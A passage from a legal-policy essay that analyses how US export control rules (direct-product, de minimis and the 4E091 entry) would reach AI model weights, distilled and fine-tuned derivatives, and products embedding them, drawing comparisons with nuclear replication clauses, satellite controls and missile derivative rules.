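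The Russia and Iran rules were an exception that the drafters of 4E091 may not have considered. Both have technology branches that name no particular entries. Any US-origin technology in group E can trigger the Russia rule, and the Iran rule requires only that the technology also be in categories 3 to 9. 4E091 was in category 4. So if F's maker had fine-tuned P on slow unlisted chips and sent the result to Moscow, F would have been the direct product of listed US technology, would itself have met 4E091, and would have been under US jurisdiction. The related rule for Russian and Belarusian military customers went further, because it covers any direct product of listed technology, whether or not the product is itself on the control list. With 4E091 gone, weights presumably have no entry in group E and cannot trigger any of these rules.

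### Text between P and S

S's maker never had P's weights and instead trained S on text that someone generated by running P. The definition of "direct product" includes services, so the immediate product of using P is the text, or the act of generating it. S is a product of the text, so it is one step too removed from P to be a direct product.

To renew the chain, as the chip rule does when a listed design leads to a chip, the Bureau would have to treat P's text as a trigger in its own right. The direct-product rules start from technology or software in specified entries, and no entry covers P's answers. Many of those answers are not even technology. The EAR exclude information outside their definition of that term, so an answer about French cooking is not subject to them. A trillion words chosen to train a model might count as technology for producing that model, but they would be at most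 an unlisted item, and no direct-product rule starts from unlisted items.

The argument that a student model is a direct product of its teacher is stronger when the student's maker holds the teacher's weights. In the fuller form of distillation, a program can run the teacher on each example, compare its probabilities with the student's, and adjust the student immediately, without saving any text. "Produced directly by the use of" the teacher describes this fairly well. This doesn't apply to S, whose maker had only P's text, but it would apply to a company that lawfully received P and used it this way. If the law depended on whether text was saved, such a company could easily evade it by saving the teacher's answers to disk before training, which makes little difference to the student.

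S2 is even further from P's weights. Its maker trained it on text from S, which was trained on text from P, so P's weights are four steps back. The definition does not extend that far.

S could still have come under US jurisdiction without being P's direct product. The equipment test applied if S's maker trained it abroad on listed chips and S met 4E091. Training S took a fifth of the threshold number of operations, but a separate note on data generated by other models would have added the operations used to train P, bringing S within 4E091.

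### A rule triggered by the parent's weights

A future rule could add the missing branch in one sentence, for example by covering any foreign-made model that meets the entry for controlled weights and is the direct product of controlled weights. That rule would cover F no matter which chips its maker used. It would not cover S, which was trained on text generated with the controlled weights and so is not their direct product. To cover S, the drafter would have to add models trained on such outputs.

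The reach of the extended version would then depend on how it described the parent. If the parent had to be of US origin, the rule would cover S, since P is American, but not S2, since S is a foreign product. If the parent only had to be "subject to the EAR", S would qualify as a parent once the rule covered it. The rule would then also cover S2, a model trained on S2's text, and so on down the chain, as long as each model met the entry's criteria.

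| Rule | F | S | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph (l), training abroad on listed chips | Covered | Covered if it meets 4E091 | Covered if it meets 4E091 |
| Paragraph (l), training on unlisted chips | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Branch for weights made from controlled weights | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Same, plus training on outputs of US-origin weights | Covered | Covered if it meets the entry | Not covered |
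| Same, plus training on outputs of any weights subject to the EAR | Covered | Covered if it meets the entry | Covered if S and S2 both meet the entry |

A knowledge requirement could shorten the chain in the last row. Existing knowledge requirements concern an item's destination, but this one would have to concern its ancestry. S2's maker would be covered only if it knew, or had strong reason to suspect, that S had learned from a controlled model. Without an exception for published text, the rule would also cover W, which learned from web pages, and nearly every other new language model.

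### Objections to controls that reach abroad

The oldest objection concerns sovereignty. Under international law, a state can ordinarily regulate conduct on its territory, conduct by its nationals, and sometimes foreign conduct that threatens its security. A sale of foreign-made goods between two foreign companies does not obviously fit any of these categories. In 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that the ban violated international law, the French government ordered companies to deliver anyway, and the administration lifted the ban within five months.

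Defenders answer that the United States is setting terms for access to its own technology, that nobody has to use that technology, and that those who do accept the terms. This is a good answer for F, whose maker had to obtain P's weights from someone and could have read the license. It is weaker for S, whose maker may have agreed only to a website's conditions, and it fails for S2, whose maker never dealt with P's developer. It was also weak as a defense of paragraph (l), which made no exception for chips that a foreign company had bought before 2025, when no such term existed.

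A second answer is to defer to an ally's controls where the ally already controls the item. The EAR do this in a related rule. For certain lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security removes the usual allowance for small amounts of American content, unless the country that first exported the machine also controls it. According to a footnote, Japan added such equipment to its list in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. A rule on weights could similarly exempt models from countries with equivalent controls. That would address much of the allies' complaint and give them a reason to adopt such controls.

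Other governments can copy the method. In October 2025 China announced licensing for foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value, and for some goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. It suspended the measure a month later. Chinese companies publish some of the most widely used open models. If Beijing ever restricted new ones, a rule that covered every derivative would set an awkward precedent for American developers who build on them.

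Companies may also escape the rule by switching away from American inputs. This takes years in chipmaking, where a few suppliers make some of the essential machines. It would take much less time with models, since a developer who wants training text can switch to another teacher model. The Bureau recognized a similar limit when it left models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations uncontrolled because foreign sources already supplied them. A branch of the rule covering model outputs would be worth having mainly while American models were clearly better teachers than any alternative.

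A buyer cannot tell from a chip which machines made it. The EAR partly addresses this with a template certificate in which a supplier states that an item would be subject to the EAR if it went to a particular destination or customer. The certificate is optional, and the Bureau does not regard it as the only check a company should make. A similar certificate for weights could list the chips that trained them and the models they came from. A company that trained the weights itself would know both, but one that bought them from a reseller might have to rely on the reseller's word.

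The Huawei rule also worked partly because chip factories like TSMC's need American machines, spare parts and service for as long as they operate, so the United States could hurt a factory that ignored the rule. Someone who fine-tunes a copy of P needs nothing further from its developer and can store the result on a drive. The United States would still have leverage mainly over companies that want to keep buying American chips or using American models.

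## Controlled weights inside a larger product

B is a foreign company's software product that contains Q, the 4-bit copy of the American model P. The direct-product rules reach only one step from the technology that triggers them, but a foreign product can also come under the EAR because of what it contains. The *de minimis* rule, in § 734.4, sets the share of controlled American content at which that happens.

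### The 10 and 25 percent thresholds

In the August 2026 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts a foreign-made product if controlled US content makes up 25 percent or less of its value. The limit is 10 percent for products going to a few countries, a list that has long included Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The 25 percent limit applies to China and Russia, which are not on that list.

Only controlled content counts toward the share, meaning American items that, in the form in which they arrived, would need a license to go to the product's destination. An American part that could go to Brazil without a license adds nothing to the share for a sale to Brazil, though it may count for a sale to China.

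Most license exceptions do not remove an item from the count. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* count any item that needs a license or a license exception for the destination, apart from items eligible for License Exception GBS. Q would therefore have counted in a sale of B to a French company, even though the exception for trusted countries could have let that company receive Q directly.

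The maker values the American content at its fair market price in the country of manufacture, which is usually what the maker paid, and the finished product at its market price where it is sold. A subsidiary that gets content cheaply from its parent has to use the price an unrelated buyer would pay. If no such price exists, the maker can work from comparable prices or from the costs of production and distribution. This guidance goes back to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008), which predates the licensing of language models.

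The thresholds apply to foreign goods containing American goods, foreign software containing American software, and foreign technology mixed with American technology. Foreign goods can also be "bundled" with American software, meaning the software is shipped with the goods and configured for them. The bundling allowance covers only software that is not on the control list or is listed solely for anti-terrorism reasons. The maker has to assess any other software separately.

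Before relying on either threshold for technology, the maker must also send the Bureau a one-time report describing the technology, its market value and the reasoning behind that value. If the American share is above 10 percent, the report must name the destination country but need not name the buyer. If the Bureau does not respond within thirty days, the maker can rely on its figures.

There is no allowance for foreign encryption technology that contains any listed American encryption technology, or for many military and spacecraft items going to arms-embargoed countries. The strictest wording applies to technology for certain gas turbine engine parts, which gets no allowance when someone abroad has "redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled" it.

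Entry 4E091 was not on this list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, usually called the *AI Diffusion Rule*, amended the direct-product section but did not change § 734.4. The ordinary thresholds therefore applied to the weights the Bureau most wanted to keep from spreading.

### B at a 15 percent share

Suppose B sells for $10 million and Q accounts for $1.5 million of that, or 15 percent. A sale to Iran would come under the EAR because Q's share is above the 10 percent threshold. Q would not bring a sale to Germany or China under the EAR, because the threshold for those countries is 25 percent.

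A Chinese company that asked for Q alone would have needed a license, and the Bureau would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. By buying B, the company would have received the same half-terabyte file. If B were priced at $5 million, Q's share would be 30 percent and the sale to China would come under the EAR. At $15 million, the share would be 10 percent and the de minimis rule would let B be sold anywhere, so the rule would give B's maker a reason to charge more. Other rules might still stop a sale, such as the terms on which B's maker received Q, or the ban on American citizens supporting foreign weapons programs.

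B's maker could also lower the share by contracting to pay P's developer once instead of for every copy, because the guidance lets the maker of foreign-made software count all the sales it expects to make. If the maker pays $1.5 million once and expects to sell ten copies at $10 million each, Q's share is 1.5 percent. If it pays $1.5 million for every copy, the share stays at 15 percent however many it sells.

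All of this assumes that Q counts as software. The Bureau of Industry and Security described AI models as "software programs" in its introduction to the January 2025 rule, but it put their weights on the control list as technology. No provision deals with foreign software that contains American technology, so B's maker could argue that B is outside the EAR whatever Q's share of it. The better answer is that Q is still a US-origin item, which the EAR cover wherever it is, so the maker reexports Q whenever it ships B abroad. The maker certainly does so if the buyer can open the installation folder and copy the weights file.

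The form in which Q travels would have mattered more than the 15 percent, as a sale to China illustrates.

| What the maker ships to China | Relevant provision | Result at a 15 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign software containing Q, with weights treated as software | Software in software | Exempt |
| The same, with weights treated as technology | None | Q needs its own license |
| A foreign-made server with Q on its disk, with weights treated as software | Bundled software, but 4E091 was not purely an anti-terrorism control | Q needs its own license |
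| A foreign model mixed with Q, with weights treated as technology | Technology mixed with technology | Exempt after the one-time report |

Controls imposed outside the list create another gap. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for foreign access to two of its models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) dates the order to June 12 and its withdrawal to June 30. A letter from House members, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), gives § 744.22(b) as the order's legal basis, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) links it to provisions on foreign military intelligence. Those provisions are in part 744 of the EAR, which the de minimis guidance tells makers to ignore when they identify controlled content. While the order was in effect,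 either model's weights would apparently not have counted as controlled content in a foreign product, even though the weights alone needed a license for every country.

Without an entry like 4E091, closed weights would presumably be unlisted. The Bureau's guidelines count unlisted items as controlled content only for certain sanctioned countries, so B could then go to China whatever share of its value the weights made up.

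### The see-through rule and satellites

The simplest fix would be to give weights no allowance. The US State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) already work this way for items on the US Munitions List. A listed part stays controlled after a manufacturer builds it into another product, whatever its share of that product's value. Lawyers call this the *see-through rule*, because officials look through the product to the part.

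In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million over exports of commercial jets that had a small gyroscope chip in a backup flight instrument. The chip was on the list because missiles also used it. It cost about $2,000, or 0.004 percent of the value of a $50 million aircraft.

The government later relaxed the rule for a few such parts by moving them to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction once a manufacturer builds them into a civilian product. Under the Bureau's guidelines, these parts always count as controlled content, even for destinations where an ordinary part would not, but the percentage thresholds still apply.

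In 1998, Congress ordered commercial communications satellites onto the Munitions List after American companies shared technical findings with China following a failed rocket launch. From 1999, Washington could block the launch of a European satellite on a Chinese rocket if the satellite contained even one listed American component. Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded with a version of its satellite that it marketed as "ITAR-free", and Chinese rockets launched several.

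According to industry figures, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from about 63 percent in the late 1990s to a little over 40 percent a decade later. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, blamed export rules for $21 billion in lost revenue between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. A Commerce Department survey published in 2014 found between $1 billion and $2 billion in lost sales from 2009 to 2012, or at most $500 million a year. The two estimates cover different years and parts of the industry, but the association also had a reason to want a large number.

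The cause of the decline is also in dispute. American satellite makers did unusually well in the late 1990s, when they were building large fleets for the satellite telephone companies Iridium and Globalstar. Both companies went bankrupt within a few years, and demand for new satellites fell. European manufacturers had government support and were improving anyway. Customers typically order only about twenty large commercial satellites a year, so a few contracts can move a country's share by several points. The see-through rule clearly led one major competitor to design out American parts, but it probably explains only some of the lost sales.

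Designing out the controlled parts was also harder than it looked. In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle State Department charges that included treating listed parts as unrestricted. Some of those parts had gone into Thales Alenia Space's supposedly ITAR-free satellites, and the company gave up the product line. Congress had by then allowed the President to move commercial satellites off the Munitions List, and most of them moved to Commerce control in 2014. The usual de minimis thresholds now apply to them for most destinations, but there is no de minimis allowance for arms-embargoed countries, including China.

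That compromise would suit weights better than the plain thresholds or a worldwide see-through rule. It would have stopped the sale of B to China without requiring a German hospital to ask the US government about every program that contains an American model. Under a worldwide rule, B's maker could replace Q with another company's weights and retest the product in weeks. The United States would lose the sale, although B would no longer contain controlled weights.

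### What a copy of the weights is worth

A percentage threshold makes sense for ordinary parts because few people buy a tractor to get one American valve. Removing the valve is inconvenient and yields only one, and ordering a valve is easier. By contrast, someone who buys B can copy Q from it repeatedly. B's maker could encrypt the file, but the program has to decrypt the weights to run them, so a skilled buyer could probably recover them unless special hardware prevented it.

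There is also no obvious price to use in the calculation. Developers of closed models mostly sell access and rarely hand over the file, so there may be no comparable sale. The maker would then use costs instead. The computation for P's training would cost about $500 million, assuming a chip that rents for $2 an hour and achieves a third of its full speed of 10^15 operations a second. Sending Q's half terabyte abroad costs $25 at 5 cents a gigabyte.

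| Basis for valuing Q | Value | Share of B's $10 million price |
|---|---|---|
| Fee that B's maker paid | $1.5 million | 15% |
| Full cost of P's training computation | $500 million | 5,000% |
| The same cost divided among 1,000 licensees | $500,000 | 5% |
| Cost of sending the file | $25 | Under 0.001% |

A share of 5,000 percent is absurd, and the Bureau is unlikely to accept $25. Either of the middle two figures is defensible, but one puts the share above 10 percent and the other below it. The guidance allows any reliable method that fits the maker's business practice, so two honest companies could reach different results for the same file. A company that stole Q would have no advantage, because the guidance calls for a fair market price even when the actual cost was zero.

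Value also has little to do with danger. If P's developer halved its fee because a competitor had released a similar model, B's share would fall to 7.5 percent, but Q could still do everything it did before. The lower fee might mean that controlling Q had become pointless because a similar model was available elsewhere, but it might equally mean that the developer wanted more customers.

### Whether F is a mixture or simply P

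F's maker might use the de minimis rule differently. The rule covers foreign technology "commingled with or drawn from" American technology, and F, fine-tuned abroad, looks like technology drawn from P. If the maker paid $1.5 million for P and sells F for $10 million, the share is 15 percent again. After filing the one-time report, the maker could send F to most of the world.

Measuring by cost reverses the result. F's additional training used one three-hundredth as many operations as P's, which would cost about $1.7 million at the same rates. P would account for more than 99 percent of the combined cost, and F would fail both thresholds.

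Under § 770.3 of the EAR, which § 734.4 refers to, American technology keeps its origin when people abroad redraw it, consult it or mix it with other technology. New technology based on it is also subject to the EAR unless the de minimis rule exempts it. F's maker therefore has to show that F is foreign technology containing some of P, rather than a modified version of P.

It could point out that fine-tuning usually changes nearly all of P's weights. But most of the changes are tiny, and a count of altered numbers would make F entirely foreign after a single day's training. Adapters show why the argument is weak. If a company exports P with A as a separate file, P is obviously a US-origin item and no percentage applies. Adding A's numbers to P's takes a few minutes and produces a model that gives practically the same answers as the two files used together. It would be odd if that step turned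 P into foreign technology and made a 25 percent allowance available.

Under a note in the guidance, technology used to design or produce foreign software does not count as part of that software. If F is software, its maker could also argue that P was only a tool for producing it. The note fits a company that sells computer code written by P, because the code contains none of P's weights. But F's file started as a copy of P's, so P also supplied the material for F.

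Merging P with a foreign model that shares its architecture can produce a real mixture. Even then, the proportions are a poor guide to value, because a blend that takes 20 percent of each weight from P might do nearly everything P does or hardly work at all. F has no foreign parent, so the simplest reading is that its maker has a modified copy of P and the percentages are irrelevant.

### Products that call the model remotely

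Suppose a competitor of B's maker sells a nearly identical program that leaves P on its developer's servers and sends each question there. Under the guidance, American content counts as part of a foreign product only if it is essential to how the product works, customarily included in its sale, and reexported with it. P may be essential to this program, and the program's price may include access to P, but the weights are not reexported with the program, so the controlled share is zero even if P generates every answer.

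The program might arrive with a password for P's servers. The EAR's controls on software keys probably don't cover that password. The EAR apply the same controls to a key that lets a customer use software as to the software itself, and a password to a model's interface is a little like such a key. But the key provision deals with software and hardware, while 4E091 treated weights as technology, and the Bureau had chosen not to restrict access through interfaces. Whether remote access should count as an export at all is a separate question about controls on the parent.

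B's maker could copy this design by removing Q from the program and running Q on its own server. Customers in Brazil would then receive only answers, which is safer than giving each of them a copy of Q. But if the maker opened a server in Brazil to improve response times, it would have to send Q there. That would be an ordinary reexport of Q, with no larger product to reduce Q's share.

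## Nuclear replication clauses and the presumption of descent

Under the direct-product and de minimis rules, officials have to find out how a foreign item was made or what it contains. In the 1970s the main exporters of nuclear equipment tried a method that avoided much of this work. Before a sale, the buyer's government had to agree that certain plants it built later would count as copies of the one it was buying, whether or not anyone could prove they were.

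In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test worried nuclear exporters, who began meeting in London the next year. On September 21, 1977, fifteen governments adopted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for nuclear transfers* (1977). The group coordinates its members' export rules, and its guidelines are a shared policy rather than a treaty.

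### The clause of 1978

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, measures the material there and checks operators' records to detect any diversion to weapons. These measures are called *safeguards*. Safeguards on an imported plant do not cover a second plant that the buyer's engineers build from what they learned at the first. Paragraph 6 of the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978), also known as INFCIRC/254, set out the suppliers' answer for the three kinds of plant that matter most for weapons. Enrichment plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used fuel, and heavy-water plants make a liquid that lets a reactor run on natural uranium.

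Paragraph 6 extended the conditions of the sale (no explosive use, physical protection and safeguards) to any such plant that used the supplier's technology. This included technology that the buyer obtained from an imported plant or its most important components, so a state that took a centrifuge apart and copied it faced the same conditions as one that had received the drawings.

It is hard to prove that a plant used the supplier's technology, because a government that wants bombs can claim that its own engineers designed the plant. The buyer therefore also had to accept safeguards on any plant "of the same type" that it built during an agreed period. An annex listed eight processes: four for enrichment (gaseous diffusion, gas centrifuge, jet nozzle and vortex), one for reprocessing and three for heavy water. If a supplier transferred technology for one of these processes, every other plant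 in the buyer's country that used that process counted as the same type.

During the agreed period of at least 20 years, there was a "conclusive presumption" that any plant of the same type used the transferred technology. The buyer could not rebut this presumption, even with complete records of independent work. The period ran from the day a plant began operating, not from the sale. If a supplier handed over centrifuge drawings in 1980 and the buyer started its first centrifuge plant in 1990, a 20-year presumption covered every centrifuge plant that started before 2010. The text counted from "a facility of the same type built after the transfer of technology" without specifying the first one, so a supplier could argue that each new plant restarted the period.

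When the period ended, only the presumption lapsed. The buyer still had to keep an agreement in force that let the IAEA inspect any plant that the buyer identified as using the technology, or that the supplier identified after consulting the buyer.

The conditions also applied when the buyer exported listed equipment that it had made with the supplier's help. The third country had to give the same assurances as the buyer, including the promise to require them for its own exports, so they would pass to a fourth country and a fifth. The American definition of a direct product stops after one step, but this obligation had no such limit.

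For the clause's purposes, technology meant only technical data in physical form that the supplying country had designated as important to the design, construction, operation or maintenance of one of these plants. Public data did not count and, apparently, neither did what a foreign trainee remembered. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (2000) records that by March 2000 the suppliers had widened the definition to include training, skills and working knowledge, and that the supplier no longer had to designate the technology.

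### The agreements of 1975 and 1976

Suppliers had already written such clauses into individual sales. According to the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 22 September 1975*, France's agreement with South Korea covered French nuclear material and equipment, and any items South Korea made or used based on French information. The clause soon mattered little because South Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 31 October 1975* (1976) dates the start of those wider safeguards to November 14, less than two months after the French agreement. Under American pressure, South Korea then cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant.

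West Germany's sale to Brazil, signed in June 1975, was much larger and combined reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. Washington had tried to delay it. *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State* recounts an American proposal to hold up all pending agreements for enrichment and reprocessing plants until the suppliers could discuss common policies. The West German ambassador replied that his government had obtained the best terms it could from Brazil and doubted that the suppliers would agree.

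The safeguards agreement between Brazil, West Germany and the IAEA, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1976), shows how the presumption worked in practice. The supplying government designated the information it transferred as "relevant technological information". When it first transferred information on enrichment, reprocessing or any of three other subjects, it had to describe it adequately to the IAEA, including the physical or chemical process involved. For the next 20 years, the agreement treated any plant or specially designed equipment in the receiving country as derived from that information if it relied on "the same or essentially the same" process.

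Brazil had to report such plants itself. If West Germany thought Brazil had left one out, it had to consult Brazil promptly, and either government had to tell the IAEA about any disagreement. The agreement did not let West Germany put a plant on the IAEA's list over Brazil's objection.

France's agreement with Pakistan, signed three weeks later, gave the supplier more power. Under the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 18 March 1976* (1976), France could report a derived plant on its own after consulting Pakistan. If the agreement had lapsed, it would automatically come back into force if Pakistan used French information to build a reprocessing plant.

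| Term | Brazil and West Germany, 1976 | France and Pakistan, 1976 | Suppliers' guidelines, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants presumed derived | Same or essentially the same process as the one described to the IAEA | Any reprocessing plant using solvent extraction | Same process, from a list of eight |
| Length of the presumption | 20 years from the description | Left for the two governments to agree | At least 20 years from a plant's first operation |
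| Who reports a derived plant | Brazil, with West Germany able to dispute an omission | Either government, France after consulting Pakistan | Either government, the supplier after consulting the buyer |

Solvent extraction, the standard method of reprocessing, separates plutonium by dissolving used fuel in acid and mixing the solution with an organic liquid. Pakistan had no practical alternative, so the presumption would have covered almost any plant it could build. The presumption's weakness was that the agreement did not specify the period it covered. France stopped work on the contract in 1978, and Pakistan later separated plutonium without safeguards at another plant, near Rawalpindi. Whether the presumption applied to that plant depended on the length of the unspecified period.

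France used the same kind of provision in its agreement with South Africa. *France-International Atomic Energy Agency-South Africa* (1977) reprints the agreement with a note that transfers of technological information would trigger safeguards.

### Brazil's centrifuges

West Germany could not sell Brazil centrifuge technology on its own because it shared that technology with Britain and the Netherlands. Instead it offered the jet nozzle, an enrichment method that German scientists had developed but nobody had used commercially. Interviews published by the Wilson Center suggest that Brazil's negotiators accepted it because they did not understand the technical issues or had no other way to close the deal. Several officials also recalled that the safeguards were much stricter than they had expected, and stricter even than those under the NPT.

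The jet nozzle used a great deal of electricity and never reached commercial production in Brazil. In 1979 the Brazilian navy began a secret program to enrich uranium with centrifuges, outside the German agreement and without safeguards. In September 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil had succeeded.

If West Germany sent the IAEA its description of the jet nozzle in 1976, the presumption would have run until 1996, so the centrifuges came well within the period. They escaped the presumption because they used a different process. The suppliers' list of 1978 treats the jet nozzle and the centrifuge as separate types, but Brazil's own agreement had no such list, and its phrase "essentially the same" left some room for argument. In a jet nozzle, uranium gas mixed with a lighter gas rushes around a tightly curved wall and the heavier molecules drift outward, while in a centrifuge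 a spinning cylinder pushes them outward. Both methods separate molecules by centrifugal force, so a determined supplier could have called them one physical process.

West Germany does not seem to have pressed the point, and it would probably have lost if it had. A fixed wall with gas flowing past it poses very different engineering problems from a rotor spinning at or above the speed of sound, and the drawings for one are little help in building the other. The narrow reading was also fair if the navy really did the work itself.

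Brazil had also promised safeguards on any plant that actually used German information, whatever its process, but where the presumption did not apply, somebody had to prove the use. Some analysts have suspected that German centrifuge specialists privately helped the navy. Even if they did, their help might not have triggered safeguards, because the agreement covered only information that a government had designated and transferred.

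A wider definition of type, such as "any enrichment plant", would have covered the centrifuges. It would also have given West Germany a say over a technology it had refused to sell, and Brazil would have had a good reason to buy from someone else.

The dispute over descent became unimportant when Brazil accepted safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, because inspectors who visit every enrichment plant in a country don't need to know which foreign drawings its engineers used. Brazil and Argentina signed a joint agreement in December 1991 that, according to the IAEA, took effect on March 4, 1994. Nuclear Engineering International reported in the late 1990s that all of Brazil's nuclear facilities were under full safeguards and that the country had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1996. The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 26 February 1976* notes that the parties suspended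 safeguards under the German agreement in October 1998.

### What replaced the clause

In letters sent with the 1978 guidelines, the Soviet Union and three of its allies urged suppliers to sell only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted that condition in April 1992. It also kept the replication clause, partly because the new condition did not apply to older contracts, and both were in the guidelines of March 2000. In a revision that the IAEA circulated in 2006, later paragraphs had moved up by one number, which suggests that the members had dropped paragraph 6 since 2000.

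The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) no longer contain the presumption, the 20-year period or the list of types. Suppliers may sell listed items to a country without nuclear weapons only if safeguards cover all its present and future peaceful nuclear activities, with narrow exceptions for older contracts and for the safe operation of existing plants. Parts of the old clause remain:

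- A buyer of enrichment technology should promise not to produce uranium enriched above 20 percent, either in the plant it buys or in any plant that relies on the same technology.
- A country that exports listed items derived from a supplier's plant or technology must obtain the same assurances that it gave.
- The original supplier must consent to the export of enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plants of the same type that derive from what it sold.

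The suppliers also changed what they sell. For established enrichment methods, they should avoid sharing design and manufacturing technology and should provide equipment under conditions that do not "permit or enable replication", so that the buyer can run the machines without learning enough to build more.

Safeguards on everything depend on states declaring what they have and staying in the system. Iran had accepted them but secretly built an enrichment plant at Natanz, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. Its centrifuges descended from a design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands in the 1970s. No replication clause covered that design, because nobody had sold it to him. North Korea withdrew from the NPT, and with it from the safeguards, in 2003. For such cases, the 2023 guidelines tie safeguards to origin again. A buyer whose general agreement ends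 must accept safeguards on everything the supplier transferred and everything the buyer produced in connection with those transfers.

Descent also still matters in India, which the group exempted in 2008 from the 1992 condition. India's safeguards agreement covers only part of its program and directs the IAEA not to interfere with technology that India developed independently of the agreement, so someone may have to decide which technology that is.

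### Sensitive technology, mixed uranium and copied missiles

American law has its own replication clause, section 123a(9) of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1978. When the United States agrees to share nuclear technology, the clause requires its partner to guarantee that any nuclear material or plant the partner produces "by or through the use of" sensitive American technology will meet the same conditions as American exports. Those conditions include safeguards, a ban on explosive use and American consent to further transfers.

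Section 123a(9) has no list of types, time limit or presumption, so it never expires, but someone has to show that the partner used the technology. Sensitive technology can include methods that nobody has yet used on an industrial scale. The Federal Register's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2013) describes joint research with South Korea on recycling used fuel by an electrochemical process. The US government classed the technology as sensitive because it was not public and was important to reprocessing, although it expected the results to apply to South Korea's used fuel only "eventually".

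"By or through the use of" is wider than "immediate product". A company that holds P might get around a direct-product rule by saving P's answers to disk before training a student on them. This would not get it around a rule worded like section 123a(9), because it would still have produced the student through the use of P. That wording would not cover S, whose maker received only answers.

Australia, Canada and the United States attach conditions to the uranium they export. Once a fuel plant mixes uranium from different countries, the atoms can't be told apart, so accountants assign each country's conditions in proportion to its share of the mixture. If 30 tonnes of Australian uranium go into a batch of 100, then 30 percent of the product is under Australian conditions, and so is 30 percent of the plutonium that forms when a reactor burns it. Unlike the US de minimis rule, this method has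 no threshold of 10 or 25 percent below which the conditions disappear.

By the same arithmetic, P's share shrinks with each generation of its descendants. S took 30 percent of its training from P, and S2 took 30 percent from S, so P's share is 30 percent of S and 9 percent of S2. Two generations later it is below 1 percent. Officials do not have to choose a last generation, and P's share of W would be only the tiny fraction of web text that P wrote.

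Assigning export conditions by share works for uranium because the total amount stays the same. If Australia exports 30 tonnes, its conditions never cover more than those 30 tonnes and the material that forms from them. A parent model can generate training text for any number of student models, so its total share across them has no limit. Uranium can also be divided, so an operator can hold 30 percent of a batch under one set of rules and the rest under another. Nobody can separate 30 percent of a student model, so a regulator would have to control all of it or none of it, and would need a threshold share to decide which.

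The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven governments founded in 1987, sets conditions on derivatives before any exist. If an export could contribute to a missile for weapons of mass destruction, the buyer's government must promise not to modify or replicate the item without the supplier's consent. It must also promise not to pass on the item or its "replicas" or "derivatives" without that consent. The regime's guidelines appear not to define either word.

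North Korea's missiles show why the word "derivative" is useful alongside "replica". North Korea obtained Soviet Scud missiles from Egypt around 1980, copied them, enlarged the design into a longer-range missile called the Nodong, and sold that to Iran and Pakistan. The first copies were replicas. The Nodong had a bigger engine and body, so it was clearly a derivative rather than a replica. These events began before the regime existed, so no assurance covered them.

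Of all these instruments, the missile assurance fits F most closely. Fine-tuning P is a modification and F is a derivative, so F's maker would need consent both to make it and to pass it on. The assurance applies whether F is a new product or just P with slightly different numbers.

### A replication clause for P

Suppose the United States let P's developer license the weights to a foreign company on condition that the company accepted a replication clause. The nuclear version of this clause depended on a known buyer, a few large plants that were hard to hide, a workable definition of "type", and inspectors. These conditions hold to different degrees for F, S and W.

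If F's maker got P under a license, it is a known buyer and could promise to report every model it made from P, keep each one under P's conditions, and demand the same promise from anyone who received a copy. That would bring F under control without any argument about equipment or percentages. If F's maker stole P, it promised nothing, as Khan promised nothing to the Dutch. S's maker may have accepted a website's terms under a false name, or bought the text from someone who had. W's maker never dealt with P's developer, so the developer had no chance to ask it for a promise.

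Training F or S is harder to detect than reprocessing nuclear fuel. Running at a third of full speed, 1,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would complete F's training in about five weeks, and an ordinary fine-tuning job needs far less computing. Inspectors could not realistically notice either. S needs about ten weeks on 10,000 chips. A site of that size is easier to find than F's, but there are thousands of data centers, and one training a student model looks the same from outside as one running a bank's software. A reprocessing plant needs thick shielding and remote-handling equipment, which have few other uses. It also stays in one place, while F's maker can copy F to another country in an hour.

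Architecture is the nearest thing to a nuclear process type. F has exactly P's arrangement of layers and tables of weights because its maker started from P's file, so a "same type" test would identify it quickly. If P's architecture is secret and a licensee produces a model with the same number of layers, table sizes and token vocabulary, the licensee almost certainly did not arrive at them independently. If P's architecture is public or follows a popular open design, the test would also pick up models the licensee trained from scratch.

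S can have any size and architecture, so it escapes this test as Brazil's centrifuges escaped theirs. But the navy's engineers probably got little from the jet nozzle, while S got a large part of its training from P, so the test's result is defensible for Brazil and bad for S. Widening the type to all large language models would cover S, but it would also cover W and practically every other new model, most of which got little or nothing from P.

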